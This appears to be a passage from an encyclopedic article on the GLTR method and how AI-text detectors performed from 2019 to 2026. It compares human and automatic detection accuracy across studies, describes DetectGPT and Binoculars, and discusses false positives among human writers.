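- Programmers and writers had found good uses for the smaller models, such as completing code and correcting grammar.

The report also listed detection research among the findings that gave OpenAI confidence to publish. The results of that research were mixed, since the full model's text was the hardest to detect but also the most useful for training detectors. OpenAI published its own detector too, while admitting that this would help adversaries evade it. GLTR supported OpenAI's advice on how to detect synthetic text, but OpenAI did not give GLTR as a reason for the release.

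### The retest by Ippolito and colleagues

OpenAI's November report also cited new evidence on how well people detect generated text without help. Ippolito and colleagues asked people to judge whether excerpts of up to 192 tokens were written by a human or a machine. About half were by GPT-2. Paid online workers did no better than guessing. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group were right 71.4% of the time on the longest excerpts.

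The students had the most trouble detecting top-k text, which the classifiers detected most easily. Ippolito and colleagues explained that a model restricted to likely words seldom misuses a word, which is the kind of error people notice. The restriction also makes the model overuse common words, a pattern that people overlook but software detects easily. GLTR seems ideal for this kind of text because it shows people a statistical pattern they would otherwise miss.

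Yet GLTR's rank buckets did very badly in the same study. Ippolito and colleagues used the 774M GPT-2 both to generate the texts and to rank the words, and took the human texts from WebText. The table gives the AUC of each classifier on 192-token excerpts.

| What the classifier used | Top-k, k = 40 | Nucleus, 96% | Untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GLTR rank buckets | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Fifty rank buckets | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
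| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Gehrmann and colleagues had reported 0.87 for their buckets. Ippolito and colleagues thought the gap was probably due to the human texts, because their own were the same kind of web pages that GPT-2 had learned from. This explanation fits untruncated sampling well, because such sampling leaves GLTR little to detect if the model has learned WebText's word choices.

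It cannot explain the 0.52 for top-k text. Because the same model wrote and ranked the words, the machine text should have contained no words outside the top 100. The prompt was a single word that stayed in the excerpt, so missing context should not have changed the ranks. If people chose a word outside the top 100 just 2% of the time, about 98% of 192-token excerpts of human web text would contain at least one, and checking for such words would be enough to give an AUC of 0.99. An AUC of 0.52 implies that only about 4% of the human excerpts contained one.

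The fifty buckets make the result stranger. Each covered 1,000 ranks, so all the top-k text should have fallen into the first bucket, and the score of 0.76 must have come from human words ranked outside the top 1,000. Those words are also outside the top 100, so the four buckets should have done at least as well as the fifty.

Differences in how the two teams defined the buckets don't resolve this. Gehrmann and colleagues wrote that their classifier used GLTR's colours, which change at ranks 10, 100 and 1,000, but they also reported a result for words ranked first, which have no colour of their own. Ippolito and colleagues described GLTR's boundaries as 1, 5 and 100. Both versions include the boundary at 100, which is the only one the argument depends on.

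Later work also suggests that the score was too low. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) used the colour boundaries with the full GPT-2 as the detection model. Their human texts also came from WebText, and the classifier was right 75% of the time on a mixture of top-k and untruncated text from all four model sizes. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector scored 85%. But Bahri and colleagues used documents of up to 10,000 characters and did not report the top-k results separately. *DetectGPT* tested top-k text separately, with GPT-2 ranking its own output. Average rank alone gave AUCs of 0.79 to 0.87, but the human texts did not come from WebText.

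The total-probability test shows a similar discrepancy. On top-k text, it was right 81.8% of the time when OpenAI ran it and 61% in the retest, although both runs compared GPT-2 with WebText. Shorter excerpts may account for some of the difference. A fault in the retest's probability calculations would lower both of its scores, but no one has established that there was one, and the cause of the 0.52 remains unknown.

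Ippolito and colleagues also predicted that GLTR's colour-coding would stop working as generators got better at producing good text without statistical anomalies. They had not tested whether the colours helped readers, and the disputed bucket scores only weakly support the prediction. Their nucleus samples support it better, because with a 96% threshold GPT-2 chose from well over 500 words on average at each step. Its text could therefore already contain the red words that GLTR's users had learned to associate with people.

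## How the method fared on later models, 2020 to 2026

Ippolito and colleagues had predicted that GLTR's colours would stop working. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, provided a harder test of that prediction. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2.

### GPT-3

For *TURINGBENCH* (2021), Uchendu, Ma and colleagues collected 10,000 news articles, mostly about politics, and had 19 language models write articles from the same headlines. They turned GLTR into an automatic detector by counting a text as human if at least 10% of its words were purple, meaning outside the detection model's top 1,000 predictions. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. GLTR scored 0.35 on GPT-3, while a BERT classifier trained on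 examples of GPT-3's articles scored 0.79.

The rule scored 0.35 on GPT-3, but it also did poorly on the full GPT-2, whose text GLTR was built to expose, scoring 0.45. According to Uchendu and colleagues, the rule labeled most texts human for the generators where it did worst. They had not fitted the 10% threshold to any examples, so the GPT-3 score reflects their choice of threshold at least as much as GPT-3's writing.

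Unaided readers did no better. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) at the University of Washington asked 780 online workers to judge whether stories, news articles or recipes were human or machine-written, with five texts each. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from the full GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when they came from GPT-3. They were about as confident in both cases. Many relied on spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well. Three practice examples with explanations raised accuracy to 55%, and written advice helped less. The GPT-3 texts were generated at a low temperature (0.7), so GLTR's colours, which the workers did not have, might still have helped.

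*DetectGPT* measured the effect of model size on the tests more cleanly, because each model scored its own untruncated text. Between the full GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the AUC of average log probability fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on news and from 0.91 to 0.71 on Wikipedia paragraphs. The AUC of average rank fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on news and from 0.83 to 0.74 on Wikipedia. Larger models imitated human word choice more closely, which left a smaller difference for the tests to detect.

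### ChatGPT and training to follow instructions

GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX continued whatever text they received. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was further trained with human feedback to follow instructions and give answers people liked. GLTR's method detected ChatGPT's text easily.

In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), Guo, Zhang and colleagues gathered about 27,000 ChatGPT answers and 58,500 human answers to the same English questions. They used the smallest GPT-2 as the detection model, counted the words in each of GLTR's four colour bands, and trained a logistic regression on the counts. The regression reached an F1 of 98.3% on full answers, close to the 99.8% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Its F1 on single sentences was only 71.6%, or 88.2% after training on sentences.

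GPT-2 assigned higher probabilities to the words in ChatGPT's answers than to those in the human answers, partly because the styles differed. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers came from Reddit, where people use slang and wander off the subject, whereas ChatGPT wrote formally and kept to the question.

A comparison of models before and after instruction training avoids this problem. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, generated texts of eight kinds, from news to poetry, with eleven models. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured how many machine texts it caught. For GLTR they used the smallest GPT-2 and a single cut-off at rank 10, so its score was in effect the share of green words. Three models came in both a base version and a chat version, which had the extra training:

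| Model | GLTR, base version | GLTR, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 54.2% | 67.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% | 75.4% |
| MPT 30B | 35.4% | 52.5% |

GLTR detected more of the chat version's text than the base version's every time. The prompts differed slightly, since the chat versions received an instruction and the base versions an opening to continue, but the results by sampling method suggest that the training caused the difference. "Greedy" below means always picking the most likely token. The repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains, and it was available only for the open models.

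| Models | Greedy | Greedy, with penalty | Untruncated | Untruncated, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, base | 99.6% | 56.9% | 44.5% | 0.5% |
| Open, chat | 89.8% | 67.5% | 83.9% | 38.3% |
| Closed, chat | 80.7% | – | 54.3% | – |

How well GLTR detected text from base models depended on the sampling method, as its developers had assumed. It caught nearly all text generated with greedy selection but less than half of text generated with untruncated sampling. The sampling method made little difference for open chat models. Instruction training seems to have concentrated the probabilities on fewer words, so even sampling from the whole vocabulary usually produced a predictable word.

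In *DetectGPT*, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford suggested that instruction training might be why more capable models had not become undetectable. This is plausible because a base model learns to match the probabilities of human text, while instruction training steers it toward answers that people prefer, which can move its word choices away from ordinary human usage.

GLTR in its original form did not keep this advantage. It detected 81.4% of ChatGPT's texts but only 53.7% of those from GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. Measured with LLaMA 7B, a newer detection model, GPT-4's text was still much more predictable than human text, with a perplexity of 5.0 against 9.1. So GLTR probably missed many GPT-4 texts partly because it still relied on the smallest GPT-2.

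### DetectGPT and Binoculars

Another weakness of raw probability and rank is that they depend on a text's subject as well as its author. A machine's story about something bizarre can therefore look surprising, and a person's instructions for boiling an egg predictable. Two later methods dealt with this by comparing the score with a baseline.

DetectGPT, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, compares a text with near copies of itself:

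1. A second language model replaces random two-word spans, about 15% of the words in all. It does this 100 times, producing 100 slightly different versions.
2. The detection model computes the log probability of the original and of every version.
3. The detector subtracts the versions' average from the original's score, adjusts for how much the versions vary, and flags the text if the result is large.

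Without the adjustment, the quantity is

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where x is the original and x̃ an altered version. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of its probabilities, so most changes make it less likely. People do not choose words by the model's probabilities, and a change to their text may move the score either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine's bizarre story has a log probability of −300 and its altered versions average −320, while a person's recipe of the same length has −250 and its versions average −252. Raw probability would pick the recipe as the machine's work. The comparison gives 20 for the story and 2 for the recipe, and picks the story.

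On news articles from five models, DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97, against 0.76 for the average rank and 0.87 for the average logarithm of the rank. All the tests used the same detection models, so the gain came from the comparison. The gain was smaller in some cases, and on GPT-NeoX's stories DetectGPT scored lower than the logarithm of the rank, 0.93 against 0.95.

The method was also slow, and it worked best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT did not provide. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), by Bao and colleagues, removed the repeated scoring by comparing individual tokens with the model's predictions at the same position. Dugan and colleagues reported that this made it 340 times faster.

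Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues took a different baseline in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024). Their method runs two similar language models over the text and divides the text's actual surprise by the surprise to be expected at those positions:

score = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ p₁(w) log p₂(w), with the inner sum over every token w

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities given the preceding text, and PPL is perplexity. The divisor, called cross-perplexity, measures how unlikely one model's predictions are, on average, under the other model. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the two models were identical, the divisor would be the average entropy, the third of GLTR's tests. Entropy alone had been nearly useless as a score, but it works well as a baseline for the other tests.

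The earlier examples show why. "Pot" and "Zeus" both ranked second. "Pot" carries 2 bits of surprise where the model expected 1.83, a ratio of about 1.1. "Zeus" carries 5.6 bits where the model expected 0.31, a ratio of about 18. (Binoculars averages over the whole text before dividing, and uses two models.)

*VietBinoculars* (2025), which adapted the method to Vietnamese, illustrates how subject matter can distort perplexity with a prompt asking for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. Any detection model would assign a low probability to the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist", so raw perplexity would suggest a human author. Dividing by cross-perplexity adjusts for the models' existing uncertainty in such an odd context.

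In RAID, with the threshold again set to flag 5% of human texts, the detectors caught these shares of machine text:

| Generator | GLTR | OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector (2019) | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66.6% | 96.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3 | 85.1% | 72.4% | 99.2% |
| ChatGPT | 81.4% | 53.7% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.7% | 33.8% | 91.9% |
| All eleven models | 62.6% | 56.7% | 79.6% |

GPT-2's row is not directly comparable with the other three because only it includes texts generated with the repetition penalty. Binoculars beat GLTR by a wide margin on the later OpenAI models, but it used two models with 7 billion parameters each, and Dugan and colleagues did not separate the effect of better detection models from that of the ratio it computes. GLTR held up better on later models than the RoBERTa detector, which had easily beaten it in 2019 but was trained to recognize GPT-2's text.

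### Human writers who look predictable

GLTR's features could still catch machine text in 2025. *OpenTuringBench* (2025) tested detectors on text from an open model that was not in their training data, and GLTR's F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.850 for Fast-DetectGPT. GLTR caught 99.8% of the machine texts, but 17% of the texts it flagged were written by humans.

That kind of error is inherent in the method because people also write predictable prose. In RAID, a rule that flagged any text with at least half its words in green would have flagged 99.3% of the human-written texts, and a threshold of 75% would still have flagged 21%. To hold false positives at 5%, Dugan and colleagues had to set the threshold at 73% for scientific abstracts and 86% for recipes.

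Writers who use a smaller vocabulary or a plain style face the same problem as writers of recipes. Dugan and colleagues said their results supported the finding by Liang and colleagues (2023) that detectors are biased against non-native writers of English, and opposed any use of detectors to discipline people.

OpenAI's second public detector, the AI Text Classifier, was short-lived. The company withdrew it in July 2023 because of a "low rate of accuracy", according to The AI Downside's *Can AI Detectors Tell If You Used AI?* (2026), a critical blog post. By OpenAI's figures, the classifier caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. On the imaginary platform described earlier, with 10,000 synthetic posts in a million, it would have flagged 2,600 synthetic posts and 89,100 posts by people.

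### Trained detectors in 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors improved greatly after that, but their makers' claims were unreliable. Winston, a detector advertised as 99.98% accurate, caught 71% of machine texts in RAID.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) reported an independent test run at the University of Chicago, and declared no financial conflicts of interest. They compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with an open-source one based on RoBERTa. Their method sets a cap on false positives, based on the highest rate an institution would accept, and measures how much AI text each detector can catch without exceeding it. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably. Its performance also largely held up on passages shorter than 50 words, where the other detectors became erratic. Rewriting machine text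 generally makes it harder to detect, though the effect is much smaller for some detectors than for others.

In May 2026, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* ranked seven detectors by overall accuracy score. Pangram came first with 0.982, GPTZero came second with 0.909, and Originality.ai tied for third with 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text than its score suggests, but it also flagged more human text. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT ranked lower, though researchers have kept using them as baselines, updated with newer detection models. In November 2026, *SPADE* ran both with Qwen3-8B and added a newer zero-shot method that measures how a text's score changes between a high and a low temperature.

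A detector's false positive rate now depends heavily on which of its labels count as positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT's release, almost all of which must have been written by people. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI". They also have a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly machine-written, and Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when that label counted too. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and also accepted less confident verdicts. An admissions office that treated "mixed" as proof of cheating would therefore accuse many more honest applicants than the rates for the "AI" label alone suggest.

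A detector's measured accuracy also depends on how AI text is defined. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reported high false positive rates even for Pangram, particularly under definitions that do not depend on who or what produced the text. It recommended building detectors for particular uses, since a university and a conference may want to forbid different things.

Ordinary web pages seem to be harder for detectors than essays. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English pages collected before 2022, when practically every flag would be a mistake. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If that expected number is based on the product of the two error rates, at least one detector wrongly flagged 5.5% of the pages or more. Few of the mistakes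 overlapped, so requiring both detectors to agree cut the rate to 0.3%.

### General-purpose models and experienced readers

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could detect AI-written text without any special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a text and a simple instruction to judge who had written it. They used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram's maker, but the comparison hardly favours the company, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per thousand documents against Pangram's $376.

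This ability is new. On a smaller sample, accuracy in judging the prose was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025), and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models might have seen some of the public texts in training, but their accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on stories published after their training ended.

A false positive rate of 0.01% meets the standard OpenAI thought necessary in 2019, but the rate was higher on recent news. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram considered human, and other leading models flagged up to 5%. Some of those articles may have come from AI. If none did, Carbon's false positive rate on them was 0.5%. A detector with that rate that caught 97% of synthetic posts would wrongly flag 4,950 human posts on the imaginary platform, a third of all its flags.

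Human writing edited by AI remains difficult to classify, partly because there is no agreed label for it. Some of the collections labelled a text as AI prose once a model had changed about 2% of its words. Pangram applies a higher threshold, so Desai and colleagues left it out of that comparison. Fable 5.2, the best model on such texts, matched the collections' labels 81% of the time.

There is less evidence on experienced readers. In the 2023 study by Guo and colleagues, eight frequent users of ChatGPT recognised its English answers 81% of the time, while nine people who had never heard of it did so 48% of the time. When the frequent users saw a human answer alongside ChatGPT's, they were right 90% of the time. The groups were tiny, and the answers came from the first version of ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas nevertheless treated it as established in 2025 that people with expertise in AI can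 recognise AI-written text.

Such readers may still want a second opinion, and asking a chatbot for one became respectable only recently. In May 2026, when the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI, the magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. The accusations did not hold up, and Desai and colleagues argue that Granta consulted a chatbot only a few months too early.

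Current models can also quote the passages that led to their verdict, which readers can check, as they could GLTR's colours. The reasons given are not always good. Explanations from Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes treated a date in the text that preceded modern language models as proof of human authorship. The model's accuracy on AI-written texts based on a person's ideas was 80.3% overall but 35.4% when it gave that reason.
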